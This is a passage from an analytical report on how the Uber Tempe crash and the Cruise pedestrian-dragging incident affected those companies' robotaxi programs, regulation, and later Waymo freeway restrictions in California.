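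Uber's car may not have improved much afterward. Crowe also cites a report in The Information that it could not go more than half a mile without encountering a problem, and presents this as the result of years of work. That is no better than the 0.8 miles between takeovers in March 2017. The two figures may count different things, though, and the half-mile figure is undated. If it describes the car Uber was trying to sell in 2020, the program had achieved very little after nearly $3 billion of reported spending.

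Uber's other divestments are the best evidence that cost drove the decision to sell ATG. In May 2020 it handed its Jump bicycle business to the scooter company Lime and invested in Lime as part of a $170 million deal. It later did much the same with ATG, handing the unit to Aurora and investing in Aurora. It also transferred Elevate, its flying car project, to Joby Aviation in a deal that closed in January 2021, the same month as the Aurora sale. Neither Jump nor Elevate had anything to do with the Tempe crash. Uber's *Q4 2020 Earnings Call* (2021) presented the year's deals as a way to focus on rides and delivery. Uber's actions match that description, though companies naturally describe retreats as focus. ATG was expensive and had no product in sight, so it would have been an obvious candidate for sale that year even with a spotless safety record.

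These causes are connected to the crash. If Uber had spent those twenty months testing at full scale, it might have had a better car to show its investors by 2020. ATG also kept most of its engineers while its cars were parked. At its later rate of spending, those nine months would have cost about $375 million, enough to pay for much of another year's work.

The crash therefore probably made the sale more likely, and may have brought it forward. It seems much less likely that the crash turned a healthy program into a failing one. Before the crash, Uber was already far behind Waymo and its chief executive had thought about closing the unit. The pandemic would have cut Uber's income anyway.

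### Aurora's trucks and Uber's return

Some of ATG's work continued after the sale. Uber agreed to transfer ATG's employees to Aurora. There were about 1,200 of them, twice as many as Aurora had. ATG's chief executive, Eric Meyhofer, left. Aurora (2020) said that the team would speed up Aurora's first product, a driving system for heavy trucks, and that work on passenger cars would continue. Uber had shut down its own truck project in July 2018, four months after the crash, to concentrate on cars.

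Trucks also took a long time. In October 2025, almost five years after the deal was announced, Aurora had five driverless trucks operating, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3*, and it hoped to have hundreds by the end of 2026. Aurora has since grown quickly. Paxton's *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (2026) reports that by June its trucks had driven 440,000 miles on ten driverless routes across the southern United States, and one freight carrier had agreed to buy 500 vehicles. Aurora launched a second generation of trucks that summer, and its manufacturing partner, Roush, was aiming to build them at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026).

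It is unclear how much of this success Aurora owes to ATG. Aurora had its own engineers and had begun to favor trucks before the purchase. If ATG's staff made a large contribution, some of Uber's spending on robotaxis eventually produced driverless freight, and the sale delayed the technology less than the end of Uber's program suggests.

Aurora has only just started testing heavy trucks in California. The state banned tests of self-driving vehicles over 10,000 pounds until April 2026, and Aurora's new permit requires a safety driver (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). The Teamsters union has asked a court to repeal the rules behind the permit, arguing that the DMV never properly studied their economic effects or the danger to other road users.

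Uber has returned to driverless cars by selling rides in other companies' vehicles. It has agreements with more than a dozen robotaxi makers to offer their vehicles through its app in the coming years, according to AiSeek's *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests in Four Bay Area Cities* (2026). This is much cheaper than developing a driving system, and an accident involving one supplier need not stop all of Uber's robotaxi plans, as Uber's own accident did in 2018.

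In November 2026, Uber and two of those partners, the self-driving developer Nuro and the carmaker Lucid, began testing robotaxis with nobody in the driver's seat in Palo Alto and three neighboring cities. They had already tested with safety drivers for almost a year. Employees will take the first driverless rides, according to GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026). The partners had expected to open the service to the public in 2026 but now plan to do so in the first quarter of 2027.

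## Cruise's program from suspension to closure

Cruise had more to lose than Uber. In October 2023 it had paying passengers in San Francisco and planned to open in more than a dozen cities the next year, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*. California suspended its driverless permits that month. Cruise later returned cars to the road in three cities, but only with safety drivers. General Motors (GM) stopped funding the robotaxis on December 10, 2024, 413 days after the suspension.

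### The shutdown

Cruise halted much more of its program than California had ordered. On October 26, two days after the suspension, the company parked its driverless cars across the country. Its safety drivers were still testing on November 7, but Cruise stopped them too before the end of the year, along with employees who drove the cars by hand, according to GM's annual results (2025).

Also on November 7, Cruise recalled the software that had made the car pull over after hitting the pedestrian. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the company had spent about three weeks searching old driving data and running simulations to find out when the fault might recur. Cruise reported that the updated software would have kept the car stationary on October 2.

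The recall took little effort. Cruise and GM owned all 950 vehicles, so they had no customers to notify, and Cruise had already installed the update on the test fleet when it filed the recall, 36 days after the accident. The repair therefore explains very little of the 13 months that followed. Cruise also had the much slower work of replacing most of its leaders and regaining regulators' trust.

Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder and chief executive, resigned soon after the accident. Cruise then dismissed nine other executives, called off its expansion and, in mid-December, laid off 24% of its staff. In November, according to MarkLines, GM had paused production of the Origin, a robotaxi designed without a steering wheel.

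Cruise kept shrinking after the layoffs. It once had 4,000 employees, according to *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise* (Mathews, 2024), and by December 2024 it had about 2,300. Uber had kept most of its engineers while its cars were parked. Some of the people Cruise lost may have run the passenger service, work that was no longer needed, but a company that loses two-fifths of its staff will struggle to resume where it stopped.

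### A return without passengers

Cruise resumed driving with safety drivers on May 14, 2024. Its supervised tests had stopped for about six months, compared with nine for Uber's. By July 23 its cars were back in Houston, Phoenix and Dallas. In December Cruise was still only planning to return to California, even though the state had never suspended its permit to test with safety drivers.

Cruise's engineers kept working during the halt, though they could not test their work in traffic until May 2024. In August the company issued a second recall, covering all 1,194 of its cars in the United States, because they sometimes braked unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist came up fast behind them. NHTSA had started investigating this in December 2022, ten months before the San Francisco accident. Cruise rejected the agency's conclusion, arguing that its cars did this much less often than human drivers,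 and issued the recall to end the investigation. By then it had fixed the problem, partly with updates it wrote while its cars were parked, according to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024).

GM continued to fund Cruise, saying in June 2024 that it was giving the company $850 million, enough to keep it operating into the first quarter of 2025, according to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*. Cruise hired a new chief executive, Marc Whitten.

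In July, GM shelved the Origin indefinitely and decided that Cruise's next robotaxi would be a version of the Chevrolet Bolt, an ordinary electric car. International Business Times reported that this cost GM $605 million. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, said the Origin's unusual design created regulatory uncertainty and the Bolt would be much cheaper per car. The accident probably contributed to the decision by making GM keener to save money. But the Origin was already designed without a steering wheel before the accident, so it might have run into trouble with regulators anyway.

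### Fines and losses

Three government bodies fined Cruise. All three penalized it for failing to report the dragging properly, and none for how the car drove.

| Body | Date | Fine | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUC | June 20, 2024 | $112,500 | Collision reports to the commission |
| NHTSA | September 26, 2024 | $1,500,000 | Two years of regular reports and meetings |
| US Attorney in San Francisco | November 14, 2024 | $500,000 | Three years of cooperation, a safety compliance program and annual reports |
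| Total | | $2,112,500 | |

Cruise first offered to settle the California case for $75,000. In January 2024 the California Public Utilities Commission told it to explain why it should not pay at least $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld the full story. Cruise later raised its offer to that amount, and all five commissioners approved it in June, according to the commission's *Results of Commission Meeting* (2024). They rejected calls for an independent investigation, SFist (2024) reported. Cruise's permit to carry passengers stayed suspended, and the commission gave no date for its return, according to NBC Bay Area's *CPUC orders Cruise to pay $112,500 in penalties*.

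The federal settlement was more demanding. NHTSA's *Consent Order* required Cruise to report every 90 days on how many miles it drove in each zip code, what it had changed in its software and which traffic laws its cars had broken. Cruise also had to state the safety benchmarks it would use to decide whether to expand or cut back. The order was due to run until September 2026, and NHTSA could add a third year. Cruise had meanwhile reviewed its earlier crash reports and corrected four, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

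Cruise made its most damaging admission in the criminal case. Prosecutors charged the company with giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, Cruise admitted the charge, and prosecutors agreed to drop it if the company kept to the terms of the agreement for three years. Ten months earlier, a law firm hired by Cruise had found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead officials. Because a company may admit a great deal to avoid a trial, the admission does not settle what individual employees intended, but it makes the law firm's conclusion look generous to Cruise.

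These fines were small compared with Cruise's ordinary losses. In 2024 Cruise lost an average of $4.6 million a day before interest, taxes and special charges, so the three fines together equaled about eleven hours of losses. They also equaled about 0.02% of the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise since 2016. Cruise reportedly paid the injured woman $8 million, almost four times the total of the fines.

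GM's accounts give a better idea of what the halt cost and what it saved.

| Cruise, $ million | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before interest, taxes and special charges | 2,695 | 1,701 |
| Special charges for restructuring | 478 | 1,103 |
| Cash used in operations | 1,921 | 2,233 |
| Cash left at the end of the year | 1,344 | 308 |

The special charges in 2023 came after Cruise parked its cars, and those in 2024 were mostly for shelving the Origin and closing the robotaxi business. The charges totaled almost $1.6 billion over the two years, roughly 750 times the fines. Not all of this can be attributed to the accident, since GM might have dropped the Origin anyway.

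The halt also made Cruise cheaper to run. Its loss before special charges fell by more than a third in 2024, after it laid off staff and stopped carrying passengers. But it used more cash than in 2023, and by the end of December it had enough left for about 50 days at the 2024 rate. GM therefore had to decide that winter whether to put in more money, which may explain why it closed the business in December.

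Cruise had hardly any income to offset these costs. It reported revenue of $102 million in 2023 and $257 million in 2024, when it carried no passengers. Most of this apparently came from other parts of GM, because GM subtracts almost the same amounts when it combines the accounts of its businesses. If so, Cruise earned very little from fares even in 2023, when it charged for rides.

### What GM said about its commitment

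Four months before the accident, Barra repeated a forecast that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030, according to Insurance Journal (2023). After the accident, GM retreated from its financial targets but publicly continued to support the project. In January 2024, Barra said GM and Cruise were still committed to a self-driving future. In July, she wrote in GM's *Q2 2024 Letter to Shareholders* (2024) that the company's vision for autonomous technology was "unchanged" and praised Cruise's progress. GM's executives kept promising that the robotaxis would soon return, Mathews notes, so the December announcement came as a surprise.

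GM had been less certain in private. On the day of the announcement, its chief financial officer, Paul Jacobson, told analysts that GM had been reviewing its self-driving strategy "over the past year" and had approached outside investors (Panday, 2024, *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise's robo-taxi development*). So the review must have been under way when Barra wrote to shareholders in July.

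Barra may have been sincere, since a company can review a project and still hope to continue it. But GM's public statements are poor evidence of how likely it was to keep Cruise, because admitting doubts would have driven away engineers and weakened GM's position with the investors it was courting. GM's spending is more informative. The $850 million it provided in June would have lasted about four and a half months at the rate Cruise used cash in 2024. That was enough to keep Cruise running while GM looked for partners, but nowhere near enough to build a national robotaxi service.

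### GM's reasons for stopping

In its announcement, GM (2024) blamed an increasingly competitive market and the "considerable time and resources" needed to expand the robotaxi business. It did not mention the accident.

Cruise had operating losses of more than $10 billion since 2016 on less than $500 million of revenue, according to Michigan Public's *GM to retreat from robotaxis*. Richard Bishop, a consultant who follows the industry, told Mathews that Cruise could have built a large fleet, but that profits were "way out there with a lot of uncertainty." Transport Topics reported that some investors were interested in sharing the cost, but GM decided it would still have to spend more than it wanted.

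Cruise had been expensive for years, but GM kept funding it. Before the accident, GM expected Cruise's revenue to reach $1 billion in 2025, about ten times what it was then bringing in (Liedtke, 2024, *GM is facing a Justice Department investigation*). That growth was supposed to justify the expense. The target was always ambitious, and it became impossible once Cruise stopped carrying passengers.

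GM's point about competition is also hard to separate from the accident, because the market had become more competitive for Cruise largely as a result of Cruise's own failure to advance since then. Mathews points out that Cruise had only one major competitor, Waymo, and Cruise was not obviously behind Waymo before the accident. By December 2024 Waymo was carrying passengers in three metropolitan areas and preparing to enter three more, while Cruise was carrying none. On the December call Barra credited Cruise with more than five million driverless miles, the same round figure Cruise had given before the accident.

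GM was also saving money elsewhere, as Uber was when it sold its self-driving unit. GM had just announced the sale of its share in a Michigan battery plant and was restructuring its business in China, which led to about $4 billion in charges that quarter. Jacobson said GM was applying the same principle to robotaxis. Because it was trying to save money, GM would have scrutinized Cruise regardless of its safety record.

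### Whether the accident caused the closure

Many accounts treat the accident as the cause of Cruise's closure. Mathews writes that Cruise "never quite recovered" from it. Within three months, the company had lost its California service, its chief executive and about a quarter of its staff.

Yet GM kept Cruise going through the winter of 2023, when the scandal was at its height, and then paid for new managers and new tests. It closed the robotaxi business 26 days after Cruise settled the criminal case, when much of the legal trouble was over. Regulators had not forced it to close. California still allowed Cruise to test with safety drivers, and the federal settlements did not bar it from running driverless cars in Texas or Arizona. If disgrace or legal danger had been GM's main concern, it would more likely have closed the business a year earlier.

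GM might have closed Cruise eventually even without the accident. Ford had already closed Argo AI, the self-driving company it owned with Volkswagen, in 2022 because it did not expect the company to make a profit for several years. After GM's decision, Tesla was the only American carmaker still pursuing robotaxis. Carmakers earn modest profits on physical products and have to keep paying for new models, so they may be badly suited to funding a decade of losses.

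However, GM had carried on after Ford quit. Barra's $50 billion forecast may have been wildly optimistic, but GM would hardly have repeated it if it had been about to quit too. But without the accident, Cruise would probably have lost even more money in 2024, because opening in a dozen cities is expensive. It would also have carried more passengers and probably had a better chance of finding investors. Nobody can say how long GM would have kept funding it.

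The accident's clearest harm to Cruise was the loss of a year, during which Waymo pulled ahead. Cruise had been the first to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, but it ended 2024 far behind. To catch up, it would have had to regain its permits, win back passengers and build a fleet of new Bolts, all with a smaller staff. A more patient owner might have paid for this, but GM had already put in $10 billion and was trying to cut costs.

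Cruise was expensive but had a plausible future before the accident. Most likely, the accident left it losing to its main competitor, and GM decided that catching up was not worth the price. Without the accident, Cruise would probably still have been running robotaxis at the end of 2024, but it is much less clear that GM would still have been funding them in 2030.

### What GM kept

GM wanted Cruise's engineers and software for cars it could sell to ordinary drivers. It already owned about 90% of Cruise, had agreements to raise this to more than 97%, and planned to buy the rest and merge Cruise's technical staff with its own. In January 2025 it was still deciding which employees to keep, and Jacobson expected those who stayed to be fully part of GM by mid-year, according to IoT World Today's *GM to Save $1B Annually by Pulling Plug on Self-Driving Taxis*.

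GM is starting from Super Cruise, a driver-assistance feature it developed separately from the robotaxis, despite the similar name. Super Cruise steers the car on certain roads while the driver watches with hands off the wheel. When GM closed the robotaxi business, the feature was available on more than 20 models, and owners used it for over 10 million miles a month. That was about twice the total distance Cruise's robotaxis had driven without a human driver, but driving is much easier to automate when an attentive driver is supervising.

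Barra expected Super Cruise to bring in about $2 billion a year within five years. That was far less than the roughly $50 billion a year she had once forecast for Cruise by 2030, but Super Cruise already had paying customers.

GM plans to move from Super Cruise to Level 3, in which the car drives itself under set conditions but a person must be ready to take over when asked. After that it hopes to reach Level 4, in which the car needs no human driver within its operating limits. Cruise's robotaxis had already worked at Level 4 in parts of a few cities. In January 2025 Barra said GM wanted to be a leader in Level 4 driving, perhaps with partners.

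It is uncertain how much of Cruise's work GM can use in cars it sells to individuals. A robotaxi company can choose a few neighborhoods, map them in detail and send staff out when a car gets stuck. It can also spread the cost of sensors over many rides a day. A car buyer expects the car to work on unfamiliar roads, at a price a family can afford. Cruise's software for recognizing other road users and predicting their movements should be useful in personal cars too, but GM will have to adapt it to different sensors and a much wider range of roads.

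Judging by its budget, GM has not abandoned the technology. It was spending about $2 billion a year on Cruise and expected the restructuring to save a little over half of that. This would leave hundreds of millions of dollars a year for self-driving work, perhaps close to $1 billion.

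## What regulators and lawmakers did

Uber and GM ended their programs largely for commercial reasons, but governments could have delayed the industry by suspending permits, blocking legislation or adding rules. Many government measures followed the two accidents, though some were already under way.

| Measure | Date | Whom it affected | How long it lasted | Under way before the accident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
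| Arizona suspends Uber's testing | March 26, 2018 | Uber | Uber left the state in May | No |
| California allows driverless testing | April 2, 2018 | All companies | Updated in April 2026 | Yes |
| AV START Act fails in the Senate | End of 2018 | All companies | No comparable law has replaced it | Opposition began in 2017 |
| NHTSA orders companies to report crashes | June 2021 | All companies | Loosened in 2025 | No |
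| California suspends Cruise's driverless permits | October 24, 2023 | Cruise | Never lifted | No |
| California adopts new regulations | April 28, 2026 | All companies | Still in force | Partly |

### State action in 2018

Eight days after the Tempe crash, Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended Uber's testing in a letter to the company. The suspension had little effect because Uber had already taken its cars off the road, and the company soon left the state for good. Boston asked the companies testing there to pause, but no state suspended testing across the industry.

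California let its new rules for driverless testing take effect that April despite the Tempe crash. Waymo received the first permit later that year, for parts of Mountain View, Palo Alto and three neighboring cities, according to Automotive Fleet. California thus became more open to driverless cars in the months after the first pedestrian death. The DMV may have examined applications more carefully because of the crash, but any delay was short enough for Waymo to get its permit that year.

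### The AV START Act

Some people blame the Tempe crash for the failure of the AV START Act, a federal bill that would have stopped states from setting their own standards for how automated cars are designed and perform. The bill would also have let manufacturers put many more cars on the road that did not meet existing federal standards, such as cars without steering wheels. The House passed a similar bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, without opposition in September 2017, and the Senate's commerce committee approved AV START unanimously.

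The bill was in trouble well before the crash. In November 2017 the committee's chairman, John Thune, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that works only if no senator objects. One Republican and several Democrats placed holds, notices that they would object, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicle Bills Stuck in Park Until 2018* (2017). The Republican, Roger Wicker, feared the bill would override state laws protecting car dealers, and he seems to have withdrawn his hold after the sponsors addressed that concern.

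The Democrats were harder to satisfy. Dianne Feinstein was "strongly opposed" to the bill and did not want untested driverless cars on freeways among heavy trucks. Edward Markey wanted stronger language on defect investigations, hacking and privacy. Thune could have tried to force a vote, but that takes a lot of Senate time, and the Senate's leaders were busy with a tax bill, government funding and $81.2 billion in disaster relief.

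On March 14, 2018, four days before Herzberg died, five Democratic senators wrote to the sponsors. They objected, among other things, that the bill would block state safety rules even if federal regulators never wrote any of their own.

Critics of the bill, including Richard Blumenthal, then cited her death as evidence that the technology was not ready. Thune argued that it showed why the country needed federal rules. In December 2018 the sponsors circulated a revised version and tried to attach it to a spending bill, but they could not win over enough critics. The bill expired with that Congress in January 2019. The two sides were still arguing about much the same issues as before the crash, such as state powers, and about whether companies could force injured passengers into private arbitration.

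The opposition predated the crash, but the crash may well have hardened it. Senators who place holds often want concessions, as Wicker did, and the Democrats had less reason to settle for small ones after a death that seemed to confirm their warnings. The sponsors still had nine months to find time for a vote, so the bill had some chance of passing, and the crash likely reduced that chance somewhat. The bill would probably have failed anyway, because a single senator could block the shortcut and Feinstein was already determined to.

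Supporters in the House reintroduced their bill in 2020 and 2021, and it failed both times. This also suggests that the crash was not the main obstacle. If lawmakers had mainly been reacting to one death, the bill should have become easier to pass as the shock wore off.

Congress had still not passed a comparable law when Souweidane surveyed its options in 2026. In May, House leaders introduced a five-year, $580 billion transportation bill (National Association of Counties [NACo], 2026). This may be the next opportunity, since lawmakers often attach smaller measures to bills of this size. But its passage was uncertain, and in mid-November campaigners were petitioning Democrats to abandon it (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*).

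It is unclear how much the lack of a federal law has slowed driverless car companies. Waymo and Cruise opened their services in states that already allowed driverless cars, and they used ordinary cars with steering wheels, which did not need the exemptions in the bill. Cruise's Origin, which had no steering wheel, did need an exemption. More generous exemptions might have eased the regulatory uncertainty that GM cited when it shelved the car.

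### Federal recommendations and crash reports

The NTSB (2019) issued its recommendations in December, almost 21 months after the Tempe crash. They would have affected every company that tested automated cars. The NTSB asked NHTSA to require each company to submit a self-assessment and to judge whether it included adequate safeguards, such as monitoring of safety drivers. It asked Arizona to have a group of experts evaluate each company's plan for managing risk before allowing the company to test. It also asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to urge other states to do the same.

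NHTSA and Arizona did comparatively little. NHTSA kept to a voluntary approach, launching a website in 2020 where companies could share information about their tests. In 2021, Arizona wrote much of its governor's policy on driverless cars into law, but still asked companies for a written statement instead of an application for experts to evaluate.

The AV START bill would have required companies to submit safety reports to the federal government, much as the NTSB wanted a year later. Its failure made the NTSB's job harder. Senators who thought the bill too weak on safety had helped to block it. They may still have been right to, since the bill would have weakened the states' authority in exchange.

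In June 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. The order also covers driver-assistance features such as Tesla's Autopilot. Crashes involving those features were a major reason for the order, while Uber's 2018 crash in Tempe was at most one influence.

The order made companies spend staff time on crash reports, but it did not keep any cars off the road. Its main effect on Cruise came later, when Cruise violated it by leaving the dragging out of its reports. Without the order, Cruise could still have misled the DMV and the press, but federal officials would have had a much weaker case for the penalties they imposed in 2024.

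Companies had reported 218 crashes with injuries and two deaths by June 2026, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing. Seven of the 218 involved serious injuries. NHTSA relaxed the order in 2025, giving companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes and no longer requiring them to report some minor ones.

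### California's new regulations

California's regulations of April 28, 2026, are the largest change to its rules since 2018. The DMV published a first draft in August 2024, ten months after the Cruise accident, and revised the text twice after formally proposing it in April 2025. The regulations also put into effect a 2024 state law, AB 1777, on how driverless cars deal with police and fire crews.

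The Cruise accident only partly explains these changes. The California Assembly paper traces AB 1777 to complaints that San Francisco's public safety officials began making well before the accident.

The most important new power lets the DMV restrict a company's driving without suspending its permit. The department can order the company to cut its fleet, limit where, when, in what weather and at what speed it drives, or require a person in the car. Under the 2018 rules, the DMV could punish a company only by suspending or revoking its permit. This was already a problem before the accident. After a Cruise car collided with a fire truck in August 2023, the DMV thought a suspension too drastic and persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily.

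Some of the other changes make the rules stricter:

- A company must test ordinary-sized cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver, and then for another 50,000 miles without one, before it can apply to offer a public service. It must also submit a structured argument that its cars and operations are safe. The old rules set no minimum mileage.
- Companies with deployment permits must now report crashes to the DMV. Previously only test permits carried this duty, though companies reported the crashes anyway. California will keep the requirement even if NHTSA drops its own.
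- Companies must report each time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and somebody has to drive it away. The DMV used to learn of these incidents from social media and the news.
- Since July 1, 2026, companies have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds.

Waymo had given the state a good reason for the last of these during a power outage in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when its cars stopped for two minutes or longer 1,593 times. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to have cars moved, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the company take its cars off the streets.

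Other parts of the regulations are weak or loosen requirements for companies. Police can now give a company a notice when its car breaks a traffic law, but the notice carries no set penalty. The rules also ended the yearly reports on how often test cars had to hand over control.

These rules have probably delayed the industry very little so far. Companies drove more than nine million test miles in California in the year to November 2025, so a serious company can easily meet the 50,000-mile requirement. It could matter more to a startup with a few cars. Heavy trucks must complete 500,000 miles, but the old rules barred them from testing in California.

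### The grounds for suspending Cruise

When the California DMV suspended Cruise in October 2023, it could not yet order a partial restriction. Its *Order of Suspension* (2023) covers Cruise's deployment permit and gives two grounds, one of which is that the cars were not safe for the public. The DMV reached this conclusion because a Cruise car tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath, which the agency thought might have injured her further. It did not fault the car for the initial collision.

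The other ground is that Cruise misrepresented safety information. According to the order, the video Cruise showed the DMV and the highway patrol on October 3 ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had moved again. Cruise's law firm could not confirm which video the officials saw. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, asked for the full video and received it on October 13.

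The dates suggest that the dragging and the omission mattered more to the DMV than the collision itself. The DMV knew on October 3 that a Cruise car had run over a pedestrian, but it did not suspend the company's permits then. It suspended them only after it had learned about both the dragging and the omission, and eleven days after it received the video. If the car had stayed where it first stopped, Cruise would quite possibly have kept its permits, at least for a while.

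In a second order, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permit for driverless testing. It treated Cruise's failure to disclose information as a danger in itself, because this had kept the department from evaluating the cars properly and promptly.

Both suspensions took effect immediately. Cruise had five days to request a hearing on its deployment permit, and the DMV would have had to hold the hearing within 21 days, but requesting one would not have put the cars back on the road. To get the permit back, Cruise had to show that it had corrected the deficiencies that caused the suspension. It could do this for the software within weeks, but showing that it had become honest would be much harder. The suspension therefore probably lasted longer because misrepresentation was one of the grounds, although Cruise was also slow to resume even the supervised testing that California still allowed.

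San Francisco hoped the suspension would affect Waymo too. On the same day, the city attorney repeated a request that the CPUC reverse its expansion of driverless services, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). A reversal would have set back both companies, but the CPUC suspended only Cruise, and Waymo went on charging for rides in the city.

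### The freeway restrictions on Waymo

Three years later, the DMV had to deal with repeated failures by Waymo. In six incidents in April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs and into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On May 18, seven more drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software either failed to recognize the zones or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. One passenger told CBS News that the car sped up through the cones and police chased it, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*.

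Waymo's safety committee took the cars off freeways the next day. The company recalled all 3,871 of its cars that could drive on freeways without a human driver and updated their software in the second half of June. The new software was supposed to recognize construction zones better, slow the car when it detected a possible one, and respond better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo began returning to freeways on June 25, and the local news report *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) dates the freeway service's return to late July.

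The repair did not last long. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. An officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported that the DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the problem had recurred despite "prior restrictions and corrective actions." To return to freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are meant to handle. The DMV has set no date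 for a decision and had not announced an end to the restriction by early December.

Waymo kept operating on city streets, where it was giving more than half a million rides a week. On the day of the order, it also stopped offering freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. It kept testing on freeways with employees behind the wheel, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Uber and Cruise had also stopped in more places than any regulator required, but they stopped all their driverless cars. Waymo stopped only its freeway rides, which mostly meant longer trips for passengers.

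### Why Waymo lost less than Cruise

An earlier case helps explain why the DMV treated the two companies very differently even though it considered both dangerous. In October 2021, a driverless test car from Pony.ai, a smaller company, hit a center divider and a traffic sign. The DMV quickly took away the company's driverless testing permit, and NHTSA later traced the crash to a rare software error. Before the Waymo order, Pony.ai and Cruise were the only companies the DMV had acted against since it began to allow driverless cars, according to the California Assembly.

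| | Pony.ai, 2021 | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the cars did | Hit a divider and a sign | Ran over and dragged a pedestrian | Repeatedly entered freeway construction zones |
| Injuries | None | One, severe | None, according to Waymo |
| Did the DMV allege misrepresentation? | No | Yes | No |
| Could the DMV order a partial restriction? | No | No | Yes |
| What the company lost | Driverless testing | Driverless testing and passenger service | Driverless freeway driving |

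The severe injury in the Cruise accident only partly explains why regulators treated Cruise and Waymo differently. Pony.ai lost its permit without hurting anyone, and Cruise kept its permits for three weeks after the DMV knew that a Cruise car had run over a pedestrian. Injuries surely still matter. It was partly luck that no Waymo car hit a construction worker, and if one had, the DMV would have been under great pressure to do more.

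The new partial penalties are a better explanation. The DMV had already looked for a milder option in August 2023, when it negotiated the cut to Cruise's fleet. Once it had one, it acted faster, restricting Waymo six days after the Burlingame incident. The choice was deliberate, since the 2026 regulations also allow the DMV to revoke a permit over an "imminent hazard", according to Inside Global Tech.

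Waymo's problem was also easier to isolate. Its cars were failing in freeway construction zones, so the DMV could remove most of the danger by keeping the cars off freeways. Cruise's car had misjudged a collision and then moved with a person under it, which could have happened on any street. Even with its new powers, the DMV might have had to require a safety driver in every Cruise car until the company fixed the problem. The suspension had nearly the same effect, since Cruise kept its permit to test with safety drivers.

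Candor probably mattered a great deal too. A partial restriction works only if the regulator can trust the company's reports about its cars, and the DMV had just concluded that it could not trust Cruise. Waymo says it voluntarily notified state and federal regulators about the construction zones, and its recall report lists the incidents by date. The DMV has not accused Waymo of hiding anything.

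Waymo's safety record is harder to judge. The company reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have, which is a reason to keep its cars on city streets. But its cars drove into construction zones 13 times in the spring, and did so again after the company said it had fixed the problem. That record is worse than Cruise's on dragging pedestrians, which Cruise's cars did once before the company updated its software.

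Waymo's size may also have protected it. Suspending the whole service would have affected hundreds of thousands of passengers a week and provoked far more complaints than suspending Cruise did. The aftermath of the 2025 power outage fits this explanation. Cruise had to halve its fleet after its cars repeatedly blocked streets in 2023, while the California Assembly paper mentions no penalty for Waymo's 1,593 stops during the outage. But a citywide power outage is a better excuse than Cruise had, and the DMV's public statements don't suggest that it considered Waymo's size.

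The new powers and the narrowness of Waymo's fault are probably enough to explain why it kept its city service. Cruise's lack of candor better explains why it lost everything at once and struggled to get it back. The DMV has not caught Waymo hiding a serious injury, which would be a clearer test of whether its size protects it.

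## Test mileage in California before and after each accident

If the accidents frightened other companies or their investors, those companies probably tested less afterward. California is the best place to check, because every company with a testing permit there must report each year how far its cars drove themselves on public roads. These reports mainly cover disengagements, when the automated driving system fails or the safety driver has to take over.

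A reporting year runs from December 1 to November 30, so "2018" here means December 2017 through November 2018. Companies do not have to report tests in other states, on private roads or in simulation, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024). Their reports also exclude driving under deployment permits, which the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million* (2026) proposed to change. This exclusion does not affect the 2018 figures, because no company had a deployment permit then, but it has a large effect on the 2024 figures.

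The table's mileage totals for 2018 and 2019 come from California DMV announcements (2019, 2020). The totals for 2020 through 2022 come from eDriving, dot.LA and Self Drive News' *California Autonomous Vehicle Testing Reaches New Milestone*, which reported the department's figures. The first permit count is from March 2018, and each later count is from the winter after the year it accompanies, when the DMV published that year's mileage.

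| Reporting year | Test miles | Change | Companies permitted to test with a safety driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About 0.5 million | | 50 |
| 2018 (Tempe crash) | 2.05 million | About fourfold | 62 |
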